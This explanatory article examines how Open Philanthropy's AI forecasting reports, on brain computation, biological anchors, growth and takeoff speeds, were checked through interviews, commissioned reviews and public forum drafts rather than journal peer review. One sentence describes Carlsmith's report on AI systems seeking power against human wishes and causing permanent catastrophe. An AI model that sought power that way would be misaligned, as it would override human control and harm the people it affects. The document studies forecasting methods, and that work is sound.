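# External review and publication practices for Open Philanthropy's AI forecasting reports

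## The reports, and what academic peer review is meant to do

Between 2020 and 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation based in San Francisco, published a series of long reports on when very capable AI systems might arrive, how fast they might change the world economy, and how likely they were to cause a catastrophe. Its staff wrote the reports, and it released them on its website or as open documents without first sending them to a journal. To have outsiders check the work, it interviewed scientists, commissioned written reviews from academics, posted drafts on internet forums and paid forecasters to criticise its conclusions. It also put several of its calculations online so that readers could rerun them.

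Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It announced its present name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but all the reports first appeared under the old name. It forecast the likely date and size of AI's effects to help decide how much to spend on the risks of AI rather than on its other causes, such as farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. It published the forecasts partly so that outsiders could find flaws before it relied too heavily on the conclusions.

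### Seven reports

Several of the reports supply inputs to one another, so a mistake in an early one could carry over into later ones. The earliest, Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that span, growth tended to speed up as the economy got bigger. A curve that continues this pattern reaches infinity at a finite date, though Roodman did not believe output would become infinite. He also reported that the model fits two periods badly. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the earlier data would suggest, and growth since 1990 has been slower.

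*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) estimates how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, basic arithmetic on numbers held in a form of scientific notation) would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Ajeya Cotra drew on this analysis for a draft report that she posted the same month. Her "biological anchors" method starts from the size of the brain, estimates how much computation it might take to train an AI system on that scale to do the hardest things people do, and then estimates when someone could afford it. She used it to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, which she defined as AI that drives gross world product to grow by about 20 to 30% a year. She asked forum readers for feedback and warned them that her numbers were still changing.

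Two reports by Tom Davidson tested whether dates like Cotra's were out of line with other evidence. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he asked what probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be reasonable for someone who knew only how much time, labour and computing power had gone into trying to build it, and that no one had yet succeeded. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he examined an objection from economics. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, and if economists had strong grounds to expect the same until 2100, that alone would rule out transformative AI in Cotra's sense. Davidson built on Roodman's model and compared it with other ways of projecting growth.

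Joseph Carlsmith's second report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is more about the dangers of advanced AI than about when it might arrive. It examines the argument that AI systems might seek power against human wishes and so cause a permanent disaster. Carlsmith split this argument into six premises and gave each a probability. In 2023, Davidson published another report, on "takeoff speeds", meaning how quickly AI might go from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it.

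| Date | Author | Question | Headline number |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Roodman | Where does the growth of the past 12,000 years lead if the pattern continues? | Output "explodes" in 2047 (median; 95% range of 16 years either side) |
| September 2020 | Carlsmith | How much computing power is enough to match the human brain? | More likely than not, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s; under 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹ |
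| September 2020 | Ajeya Cotra | When will someone be able to train transformative AI? | About 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100 |
| March 2021 | Davidson | How likely is AGI, judging only by the effort so far and its failure? | About 8% by 2036 (plausible inputs give 1 to 18%) |
| April 2021 | Carlsmith | How likely is an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070? | About 5% |
| June 2021 | Davidson | Could AI push world growth above 30% a year? | At least 10% likely this century |
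| 2023 | Davidson | How long from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them? | About three years (median) |

Most of these figures are degrees of belief, and most of the authors called them rough. In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky nonetheless used the reports then available, along with a survey of AI researchers, to publicly support his own estimate of a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He told readers that the Open Philanthropy reports he relied on had had "significant external expert review" by machine-learning researchers, neuroscientists, economists and academics who work on probability. The exception was Roodman's report, which was released as a draft with an invitation to comment. Karnofsky noted that nobody had formally reviewed it, although much of its analysis went into Davidson's growth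 report, which economists did review.

Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, added that the reviewers disagreed with the reports on some significant points, but that none of these seemed to show a report contradicting a clear expert consensus. In the same essay he said that no field of experts on these questions exists. Without such a field, there is no expert consensus to contradict, so his statement is less reassuring than it seems, and readers need to look at the reviews themselves.

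### Reasoning transparency

Open Philanthropy had a house standard for documents of this kind, called "reasoning transparency" (Muehlhauser 2017). Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the organisation, began with the question a reader brings to any analysis, which is how far it should change their view. To answer it, the reader needs to know how sure the author is of each claim, what the claim rests on, and what shortcuts the author took. Muehlhauser mainly asked authors to open with a summary whose points link to the supporting sections, show which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it.

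Muehlhauser recommended that authors say what kind of support they have for a claim, including kinds that academic authors leave out. Support can range from careful examination of studies the author is qualified to judge, through quick skimming, to a vague impression from conversations or a source the author trusted at the time but can no longer remember. One of his examples is a phrase from his own work, "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", which he thought rarely appears in scientific papers. He also recommended page numbers, direct quotations, published data and code, archived copies of sources, and notes of conversations with experts, though he acknowledged that some experts will speak frankly only if they stay anonymous.

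He knew that this could go too far. His example of the fullest form of the practice is a GiveWell review of a single charity, with 125 endnotes, and he thought that most analysts should not spend so much effort. Methods sections, open data, pre-registration and conflict-of-interest statements help readers of scientific papers in much the same way, and he did not present the norm as a rejection of scientific publishing. But he complained that many papers give little idea of how confident the authors are in their various claims, and that some cite whole books with no page number.

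The forecasting reports follow this advice closely. Carlsmith warned readers that he was trained in philosophy and was not an expert in neuroscience, computer science or physics. Davidson wrote that he had set some of the weights in his calculation by intuition. Such admissions help critics find a report's weak points, and a journal article might well have left them out.

But the standard applies only to the author, and none of Muehlhauser's recommendations requires an outsider to read the document before release. An author can be candid about reasoning that is wrong. Open Philanthropy wanted to share its findings so that others could build on them, but it decided against explaining its thinking so fully that outsiders could follow and criticise every decision. A reader might therefore be able to inspect a forecast line by line without learning how much any particular grant depended on it.

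### How a journal reviews a paper

At a journal, an editor rather than the author controls the review. The editor, usually a working academic in the field, reads the submitted manuscript first and may reject it at once if it falls outside the journal's scope or is plainly too weak (a "desk rejection"). Otherwise the editor invites referees, typically two or three specialists with no close tie to the author. Authors can often suggest referees or ask the editor to avoid someone, but the editor decides. Referees are usually unpaid, and the author does not learn who they are. In some fields the journal also hides the author's name from the referees.

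Each referee writes a report for the editor that lists the paper's faults and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. The referees often disagree. The editor weighs their reports and makes the decision, commonly requesting revisions before accepting a paper. The author then changes the text, perhaps runs a new analysis, and sends the paper back with a letter that answers the referees point by point. The editor may send the new version to the same referees, and the cycle can repeat. The journal publishes the paper only after the editor accepts it. Most readers never see the referees' reports or the author's letter, although some journals now publish them.

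Machine-learning researchers mostly publish through conferences, which compress these steps into a few months. Reviewers score the paper, the authors have a short time to reply, and the organisers accept or reject it, generally with no second round of revision.

### What to ask of each report

Peer review does several jobs at once, and a process that looks nothing like a journal's might still do some of them.

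One purpose of academic peer review is to keep authors from choosing their own reviewers. A funder that commissions reviews of its staff's work chooses the reviewers. It may choose demanding ones, but no outside party requires it to. A paid reviewer may spend far more hours on a report than a volunteer referee would, but may also hope for another commission.

Expertise is separate from independence, since the best-informed critic may be a close colleague of the author. It is also hard to say who the experts on AI forecasting are. Karnofsky thought that no job or credential qualifies someone to say when transformative AI will arrive. He divided the problem among neuroscience, probability, growth economics, history and other subjects, and he objected to relying on AI researchers alone, which he likened to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. A reviewer may therefore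 be fully competent on one part of a report while the main estimate depends on another. An economist, for example, can check a growth model without having any special insight into whether machines will ever replace the workers in it.

Peer review can also force an author to respond to criticism. Because an editor can refuse to publish, the author has to deal with a referee's objection or persuade the editor that it fails. Without that threat, the author is free to leave the text unchanged. Open Philanthropy published its own reports, so no outside reviewer could block them. Its authors could still choose to make changes, so it matters whether comments arrived while a report was still a draft or after its release.

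Review should also catch errors. Referees mostly read a paper and seldom rerun its calculations, and arithmetic may be the smallest problem in a forecast. In the simplest version of Davidson's calculation, which counts each calendar year since 1956 as one attempt at AGI, the result depends on the chance of success assumed for the first year. A chance of 1 in 1,000 gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of about 1%, while 1 in 100 gives about 9%. Checking the algebra can't show which input is right, but readers who can change the input and recompute will see how much it affects the result.

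Karnofsky hoped that making the arguments public would expose their errors. He said that he and his colleagues had first tried their ideas on AI researchers and economists, but couldn't state them precisely enough for anyone to refute them. The reports were meant to fix this, and he took some confidence from how the case seemed to survive the reviews that followed. That confidence is justified only to the extent that the reports attracted good criticism. He acknowledged this when he considered that the best critics might have found the whole subject too silly to bother with.

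Last, a journal's acceptance is a signal to people who cannot judge the paper themselves. The signal is crude because it comes without reasons, and studies of how well peer review works have had mixed results. A review published with the author's reply gives much more information to readers who work through both, but very little to those who see only the words "externally reviewed".

These functions lead to seven questions for each of Open Philanthropy's reports, set here beside the answer that a typical journal would give.

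| Question | Usual answer at a journal |
|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers? | An editor, sometimes with suggestions from the author |
| Did anyone pay them? | Rarely |
| When did they review? | Before publication |
| Could they stop or change the report? | Yes, through the editor's decision |
| Did their comments appear in public? | Usually not |
| Did the author reply? | Yes, in a letter that readers seldom see |
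| Can a reader recompute the numbers? | Only if the authors share their data and code, which some journals require |

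## Interviews with scientists for the 2020 report on brain computation

Carlsmith did much of the research for his report on brain computation by interviewing scientists. He consulted more than 30 and used what they told him as evidence, including intuitions, speculations, and factual claims he had not checked himself. Most of them discussed one part of the problem with him, whereas a journal referee judges a finished argument.

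### The estimate

Carlsmith wanted to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can do, but not necessarily the minimum needed. He compared himself to someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has one old bridge to study. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a cleverer design might use far fewer.

Carlsmith tried four methods and put the most weight on the "mechanistic" one, which counts the signals between brain cells and estimates the computation each requires. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which travel to junctions with other neurons called synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumed that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per second. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a set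 amount, which takes one operation. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations to cover complications at the synapse, and thought this would probably cover learning too. The resulting estimate ranges from 10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s to 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The other methods gave more scattered results. Scaling up from the retina gave 10¹² to 10¹⁵ using an old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ using recent neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire. The method based on the brain's energy supply suggested an upper limit of about 7 × 10²¹. Carlsmith only sketched the fourth method, which is based on how fast information moves around the brain, and did not vet its numbers.

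Carlsmith weighed these results together and judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for the task. He put the probability that it requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter summary for the organisation's blog, repeats both estimates and the warning that the science is far from settled.

### Interviewees and draft readers

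Carlsmith thanks 33 external experts by name for talking with him, 25 in neuroscience and eight in other fields. A few had already published their own estimates. Eric Drexler, for example, had argued in 2019 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's capacity.

Carlsmith made no rigorous attempt to find a representative sample. He interviewed people who worked on a relevant issue and were willing to talk. Other interviewees had recommended some of them, and some had a professional connection to him, sometimes a few steps removed. He thought these selection effects plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower numbers. So when he writes that "a number of experts" expected simple models to be adequate, readers can't treat this as a poll of neuroscientists.

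The 33 interviewees do not include three technical advisers to Open Philanthropy whose arguments appear throughout the report: Dario Amodei (now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic), Paul Christiano and Adam Marblestone. Amodei's arguments prompted the project, and he suggested the model in which a spike takes one operation. Carlsmith credits him but adds that the conclusions are not Amodei's. Only the interviewees' opinions are an outside check on the report, even where an adviser's argument supports the same conclusion.

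Open Philanthropy wrote up many of the conversations as notes, which are not verbatim, and published them with the experts' approval. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019* covers the computation needed to model different processes in the brain, and *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* covers how complex those processes are. Both conversations took place a year before the report came out. By approving the notes, the experts confirmed that their remarks were reported fairly. This guards against misquotation, but it does not commit them to the conclusions Carlsmith drew from those remarks. The notes are also incomplete, and Carlsmith tells the reader that he relies at several points on comments that are not in them.

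Fewer people read the report than were interviewed for it. Carlsmith names seven who commented on early drafts, or on parts of them. Five were also interviewees: Nick Hardy, Stephen Larson, Grace Lindsay, Jess Riedel and David Wallace. The others were Marblestone and Dan Cantu. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* describes the discussions and then adds that Larson "also read a draft". Riedel also gave detailed help with the section on energy limits. A larger group, including Cotra and Davidson, gave comments and suggestions.

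Six more neuroscientists, whom Carlsmith does not name, read a later draft. This is the part of the process most like peer review and the part least visible to outsiders. Carlsmith thanks the six in the acknowledgements but does not record what they objected to or what he changed. Only he and his employer were in a position to see the comments before deciding whether to publish, as a journal's editor would have done. Aaron Gertler posted a link to Carlsmith's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 September 2020, a week after its release.

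### The disagreement over dendrites

A neuron receives most of its signals through its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body. In the simplest models, dendrites only carry signals to the cell body, which adds them up and fires if the total is high enough. In real dendrites, signals that arrive together can interact, so that their joint effect differs from their sum, and dendrites can also produce their own spikes. Carlsmith's interviewees disagreed about how much computation it would take to capture these effects. He thought the effects were probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model when a neuron fires.

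Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory believed that "integrate-and-fire neuron models, or something like them, are adequate", according to the notes that Carlsmith quotes. This simple type of model sums its inputs and fires at a threshold, which requires roughly 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Stephen Baccus recalled estimates that about five dendritic sub-units would be enough to model a neuron.

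Eric Jonas of the University of Chicago thought dendrites could conceivably require "something like 1-5 orders of magnitude more compute" than simple addition. Druckmann, a neurobiologist at Stanford, thought it was not obvious that what a neuron does is captured even by the detailed models neuroscientists generally use. De Schutter complained that many common simplifications lack solid scientific foundations and are closer to "the way we do things".

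Amodei offered an argument that processing in dendrites should add little computation. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them takes 1,000 operations, and Carlsmith allows 10 more to turn the sum into an output, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and transforms the result before passing it to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. Since a neuron can't have more of these branches than it has inputs, the number of operations can grow by a factor of about 11 at most. Various interviewees were sympathetic to this kind of argument, but Druckmann was sceptical.

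Carlsmith also saw a gap in this argument. The factor of 11 holds for a model that processes every input at every time step, perhaps a thousand times a second. His own estimate for synapses counts only the spikes that arrive, which are much less frequent. Compared with that smaller baseline, a model that computes 100 or 1,000 extra dendritic operations per neuron at every step could require 100 or 1,000 times as much computation.

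The best evidence Carlsmith found for a very high estimate of the brain's computation was a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. They needed seven layers to do it accurately. Carlsmith calculated that this network would use about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain of such neurons. He treated the result as only suggestive, because it relied on a single unpublished study and Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might do the same job.

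He then set the competing models side by side, each scaled up to 10¹¹ neurons.

| Model of a neuron's decision to fire | FLOP/s for the whole brain | Place in Carlsmith's range |
|---|---|---|
| One simple operation, as in artificial neural networks, every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ | Low end |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 10¹⁵ | Default |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which simulates electrical currents through the cell membrane | 10¹⁷ | High end |
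| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 10²¹ | Outside |

The version of the Hodgkin-Huxley model at the top of the range treats the neuron as a single compartment, with no separate dendrites. The range accounts for dendrites only indirectly, because a simpler model with some dendritic branches would require no more computation than this one.

Carlsmith stopped at 10¹⁷ partly because simpler models had had some success in predicting when neurons fire, and partly because he saw little positive evidence for higher figures beyond the Beniaguev study. He also believed that a substantial fraction of computational neuroscientists with a view on the matter, "maybe a majority?", would consider the Hodgkin-Huxley model more than is needed. This impression of expert opinion is the weakest of his reasons. Very few of the comments behind it were public, as he acknowledged, and he already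 suspected the group he had talked to of favoring low estimates.

Carlsmith's range does not cover all of his interviewees' answers. Adding five orders of magnitude, the top of Jonas's guess, would raise even the lowest estimate from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸. Carlsmith included Jonas's comment in a long list of ways his range might be too low, next to a list of ways it might be too high. His headline probabilities leave more room for such views than the range does, since calling 10¹⁵ "more likely than not" to be enough still allows an almost 50% chance that the true requirement is larger.

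Carlsmith thought that experts' starting assumptions explained much of the disagreement. Some start with simple models that have had some success and want a reason to add anything, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want proof that a detail can be left out. Two neuroscientists could differ in this way even if they agreed about every measurement. Larson, who works on a project to simulate a worm with 302 neurons, told him that "the jury is still out" on how much simplification is possible, and that one should therefore focus on the most conservative estimates. Many interviewees also admitted that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling, the tradition a person trained in, or wanting one's own research to be tractable.

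### What an interview can check

An interview works best on a question that has a definite answer within the expert's own field. For example, Carlsmith multiplied out the sizes of the layers in the Beniaguev network and got about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond. He asked the study's lead author, who said this looked about right. The lead author was as well placed as anyone to catch a mistake in the calculation, but the answer has no bearing on whether a brain needs anything like that network.

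An author can interview experts and still use a different figure from theirs. The experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to assume that neurons fire 1 to 10 times a second on average. Zador used 1, and Konrad Kording suggested roughly 10. Carlsmith used 0.1 to 1, mainly because Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of even 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith's range may well be better, but it also lowers the estimate, and no interviewee could insist that he defend it. He did give his reasons, and he noted that a rate of 10 would add an order of magnitude to the high end. The arithmetic is simple enough for readers to redo by hand.

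An argument that spans several fields is harder to check through interviews. The ceiling of 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s starts from Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which allows about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s also requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit for every piece of useful work that a single FLOP could replace. Jared Kaplan and Riedel, both physicists, seemed to expect this to be true. Christiano pointed out that if evolution had access to ways of computing that erase nothing, brains might have relied on them from the start. The assumption is partly about what the brain computes, and the neuroscientists repeatedly told Carlsmith that little is known about that. He did not consider the argument airtight, and the versions he found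 most persuasive did not depend very directly on Landauer's principle.

The report's final probabilities lie outside every interviewee's field. Carlsmith described his conclusions as his own "subjective synthesis" of the evidence, and someone who had answered questions about dendrites or energy would have had to read the whole report to judge them. The closest thing he found to a collective opinion was higher than his range. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), the consensus seemed to be that an emulation would need a level of detail that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Copying a brain may take more computation than matching what it can do, and Carlsmith warned that strong selection effects had probably determined who attended. He also worried about selection effects among his own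 interviewees, but expected those to favor lower estimates.

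## Public drafts with runnable models of AI timelines and takeoff speeds

Ajeya Cotra let anyone read her "biological anchors" report before she had finished it, whereas Carlsmith showed his drafts to chosen readers. On 18 September 2020 she shared the draft as a Google Drive folder linked from LessWrong, an internet forum whose members had long discussed the risks of advanced AI. She also supplied a quantitative model in Python and a template spreadsheet where readers could enter their own forecasts. Ought, a research organisation, had connected the Python model to its forecasting platform, Elicit, so that readers could see what other people expected for various inputs.

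In the post, Cotra said her numbers were still changing because she had concentrated on the structure of the model. She had written most of the report before July and had not fully incorporated the feedback she had received since. She thought there might well be errors. She also asked people not to share key graphs on social media, because the conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she said the release had followed an internal review.

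### The model, and what happens when a reader changes it

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the algorithms of 2020. She used six "anchors", each based on a quantity from biology. One is the computation a human brain performs during childhood, and another is all the computation performed by evolution from the first animals with neurons to humans. For three more, she started from the brain's processing power and estimated how much training data a network of that scale would need. These three differ in how long the system must act before it gets one useful piece of feedback (the "effective horizon"). For the sixth, she based the size of the network on the size of the human genome. She then weighted the anchors and combined them into a single probability distribution. Matthew Barnett, who had written questions about AGI for the forecasting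 site Metaculus, summarised the result in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) as giving some weight to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

Cotra then forecast when such a training run would become affordable. Let S be the number of dollars someone will spend on the largest run in a given year, H the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and A the factor by which better algorithms have cut the computation needed since 2020. A system that would have needed C FLOP in 2020 becomes affordable once S × H × A is at least C. The chance that this has happened by a given year is the share of the distribution for C below S × H × A. Cotra allowed a further 20% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would not work at all. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a blog post about the report, gives the model's output as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by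 2052, the median that Cotra rounded to about 2050. Her own figure for 2036 was about 15%.

Cotra's later correction to her estimate of computing prices shows how one input affects the forecast date. In 2020 she assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP. Two years later she decided that this was too low by a factor of about 9.4 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP that would have cost $10 billion on the old figure costs about $1.1 billion on the new one. In her forecast the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, so prices alone would take about 3.2 halvings, or eight years, to fall that far. Algorithms are also improving, so the correction moves the date when a training run becomes affordable by less than eight years. If algorithms also double in efficiency every 2.5 years, the effective computation that a fixed budget buys doubles every 1.25 years, and the correction brings the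 date forward by about four years. Rising spending would shrink the change further.

One reader made a much bigger change, reporting in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the median came out at about 2030 when he kept Ajeya Cotra's other inputs and replaced only the distribution for C with one he found reasonable. He was almost certainly the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had made the same complaint elsewhere and apologised in the comment for repeating himself. In a comment on Cotra's post for LessWrong's retrospective review of its 2020 posts, Kokotajlo called her report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines but said the distribution should sit "substantially to the left".

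Kokotajlo chose the new distribution by judgement, as Cotra had chosen hers, so his 2030 date is not independent evidence for an early date. He pointed out that a more extreme distribution could push the date arbitrarily far into the future. But he and Cotra could agree on the formula and see that most of their disagreement came from one input. Kokotajlo thought people misread the model as a claim that computing power is the bottleneck. He wrote that someone who thinks data is the real constraint can enter a very high requirement for 2020 and lower it at the rate they expect data collection to improve.

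### A colleague's objection, published two years late

David Roodman, a colleague of Cotra's whose own growth model was about to appear, reviewed her report in April 2020, while she was still drafting it and before any forum reader had seen it. He criticised the way she combined the anchors. On 14 September 2022 Luke Muehlhauser, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, announced in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* (2022) that the review was now in a folder of public reviews of the report.

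Cotra took a weighted average of her anchors. If anchor i has weight wᵢ and gives a probability density pᵢ(x) to a requirement of x, the combined density is the sum of wᵢpᵢ(x). Roodman argued that averaging discards information, since in principle all the anchors measure the same quantity. A Bayesian would combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity by multiplying their densities and rescaling the result.

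Averaging the anchors and multiplying them can give very different answers. Suppose one anchor centres on 10²⁸ FLOP and another on 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Averaging with equal weights gives two humps, one at each centre. Multiplying gives a single narrow peak at 10³², a value that is unlikely under either anchor. Roodman knew this looked odd. He wanted Cotra to ask what could reconcile the anchors rather than apply the rule mechanically, and he ended up favouring a single framework with two levels of training. The lower level is the learning of one network or animal, and the upper level is evolution, or researchers trying out designs.

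Several commenters thought the 2022 post had misunderstood the anchors, which they read as rival hypotheses about what the first transformative system will be like. If that system needs only short-horizon training, the long-horizon anchor is wrong, and multiplying the two makes no sense. On this reading, Cotra's average is an ordinary way of handling uncertainty between models. That seems right for the three neural-network anchors, which cannot all describe the same system, but it is less clear for the evolution anchor. One commenter took that anchor as a soft upper bound, since Cotra did not adjust it for how much more efficient human engineers might be than evolution.

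Roodman's review reached Cotra early enough to influence the draft, but she kept the weighted average. She may already have had in mind the answer that the commenters gave. Readers in 2020 had no way to know that a colleague had questioned the method, and they did not see his objection until 29 months after he wrote it.

### Forum critics and the defence of the method

Rohin Shah, who edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, summarised the report in a LessWrong comment, and the newsletter covered it in an October 2020 issue. In December, Aaron Gertler copied Ajeya Cotra's post to the Effective Altruism Forum with her permission, noting that she might not check for comments there. The copy received no comments. Over the following years, well over a hundred posts and comments linked to the LessWrong version.

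In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, rejected the whole approach in an essay called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. The essay is a fictional dialogue in which he argues with younger versions of himself and others, written in response to what Alexander's summary describes as 169 pages of equations, graphs and modelling assumptions. According to one LessWrong reader's reconstruction of the argument, evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in quite different ways, so Cotra had to show that the computation evolution used was relevant to the researchers' search. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that her curve for algorithmic progress could not represent.

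In Alexander's condensed version of the dialogue, an Open Philanthropy character protests that the same method would also have pointed to about 2050 if applied in earlier years. Yudkowsky replies that two years before the end of the world, another such estimate will put AGI 30 years away. A method could keep giving the same date because the underlying trends are steady or because it isn't sensitive to the evidence, and neither side could tell which by rerunning the spreadsheet.

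Holden Karnofsky answered the same month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He said that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how transformative AI will be developed, and that Yudkowsky had also misread how her compute estimates related to an overall view of timelines. He also called her work his biggest "non-trust-based" input on timelines, meaning one that did not depend on deferring to other people.

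Karnofsky gave his fullest defence of the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He acknowledged most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him, but still found the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. This is a reasonable way to use a rough model, but it fits poorly with the attention that he and others gave to the median. It also makes the argument depend more on the high-end anchors, which are supposed to show that computing power will be plentiful this century even if the requirement is enormous.

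Jennifer Lin was one of two outsiders who criticized that part of the argument. Her April 2022 paper, *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. According to the judges' summary, she gave reasons to doubt that the architectures of 2022 would scale to AGI. She also pointed out that nobody knows how to specify a space of designs that contains one capable of AGI and that researchers could search efficiently. Without such a space, researchers could match evolution's total computation and still not find what evolution found, so the evolution anchor may not be an upper bound.

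Barnett posted a different complaint in February 2022. He admired the report and thought Cotra's claims for it were modest, but noticed that she had given a probability distribution only for C. She used single best guesses for prices, spending and algorithms, so the final answer left out her uncertainty about them. Barnett also thought the price forecast was too optimistic. Cotra assumed that computing prices would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years, although one analysis of the previous decade had found that they halved only about every 3.5 years. Over 50 years, computing becomes about a million times cheaper at her rate, but only about 20,000 times cheaper at the slower rate.

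Cotra had explained in the report that she gave weight to the recent slowdown, but that the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through changes in the type of hardware. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's newest chip was a bigger advance than the recent trend implied. Barnett found the historical argument weak and the argument from a single chip even weaker. He thought there was about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic.

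The comments under Barnett's post show what an open forum can add. A reader from the semiconductor industry argued that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years and the world economy about every 25, so around 2080 one factory would cost as much as the world's annual output. Another replied that more expensive factories had also made more chips, which had kept the cost per chip fairly steady, and the two went on to discuss lithography machines in detail. A third reader accepted Barnett's point about single guesses but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that extra uncertainty widens the distribution in both directions and so should raise the probability of AGI by 2030.

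Karnofsky had written that people could run Cotra's analysis in many different ways and that all of them pointed to transformative AI this century. Barnett called this misleading in March 2022. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets* (2022), Karnofsky explained that he had meant to stress how many approaches the report took, not to say that no version could give a later date. He conceded that his wording had not made this clear, "and that's my bad". Barnett replied that the median in Cotra's conservative scenario fell right at 2100, which made the original sentence true "by the slimmest of margins".

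### A draft that stayed a draft

Cotra published her *Two-year update* on LessWrong in August 2022. She revised her probability of transformative AI to about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. The post describes changes to the model's inputs and adds considerations from outside the model. She presented it as an update to her personal views and did not reissue the report.

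The most important change was to what counts as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because faster AI progress would soon produce systems that could do the rest. That also made her less sure that the first transformative systems would need to learn new skills efficiently, which had been her main reason for assuming long and expensive training. She added an explicit anchor for scaling up language models, with an effective horizon of about one second, compared with a typical value of about 32 seconds in her old short-horizon anchor.

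Some changes pointed to later dates. Cotra had assumed, based mainly on a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, that the data needed to train a model of N parameters grows as N^0.8. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should grow in proportion to N, so a model ten times larger needs ten times as much data rather than about 6.3 times as much. Commenters were puzzled that a more efficient way to train models would lead to later dates. One commenter explained that this happens only if the model's size is fixed in advance by analogy with the brain, as it is in Cotra's method.

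Cotra thanked Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano, Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson for the ideas behind the main updates. Davidson was a colleague, and Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy on the brain report and was Cotra's fiancé when Alexander published his 2022 post. All four were well qualified to improve her argument, but only Kokotajlo appears in the record as an uninvited public critic.

She acknowledged this problem, writing that for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and very rarely that they were too short, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said they were too short. She admitted that she should have been more curious about what such people thought. A report posted on LessWrong is reviewed by people who read LessWrong, whereas an editor looking for referees might have approached the people she was not hearing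 from. Later evidence has favoured the critics she did hear from, but she could not have known that in 2022.

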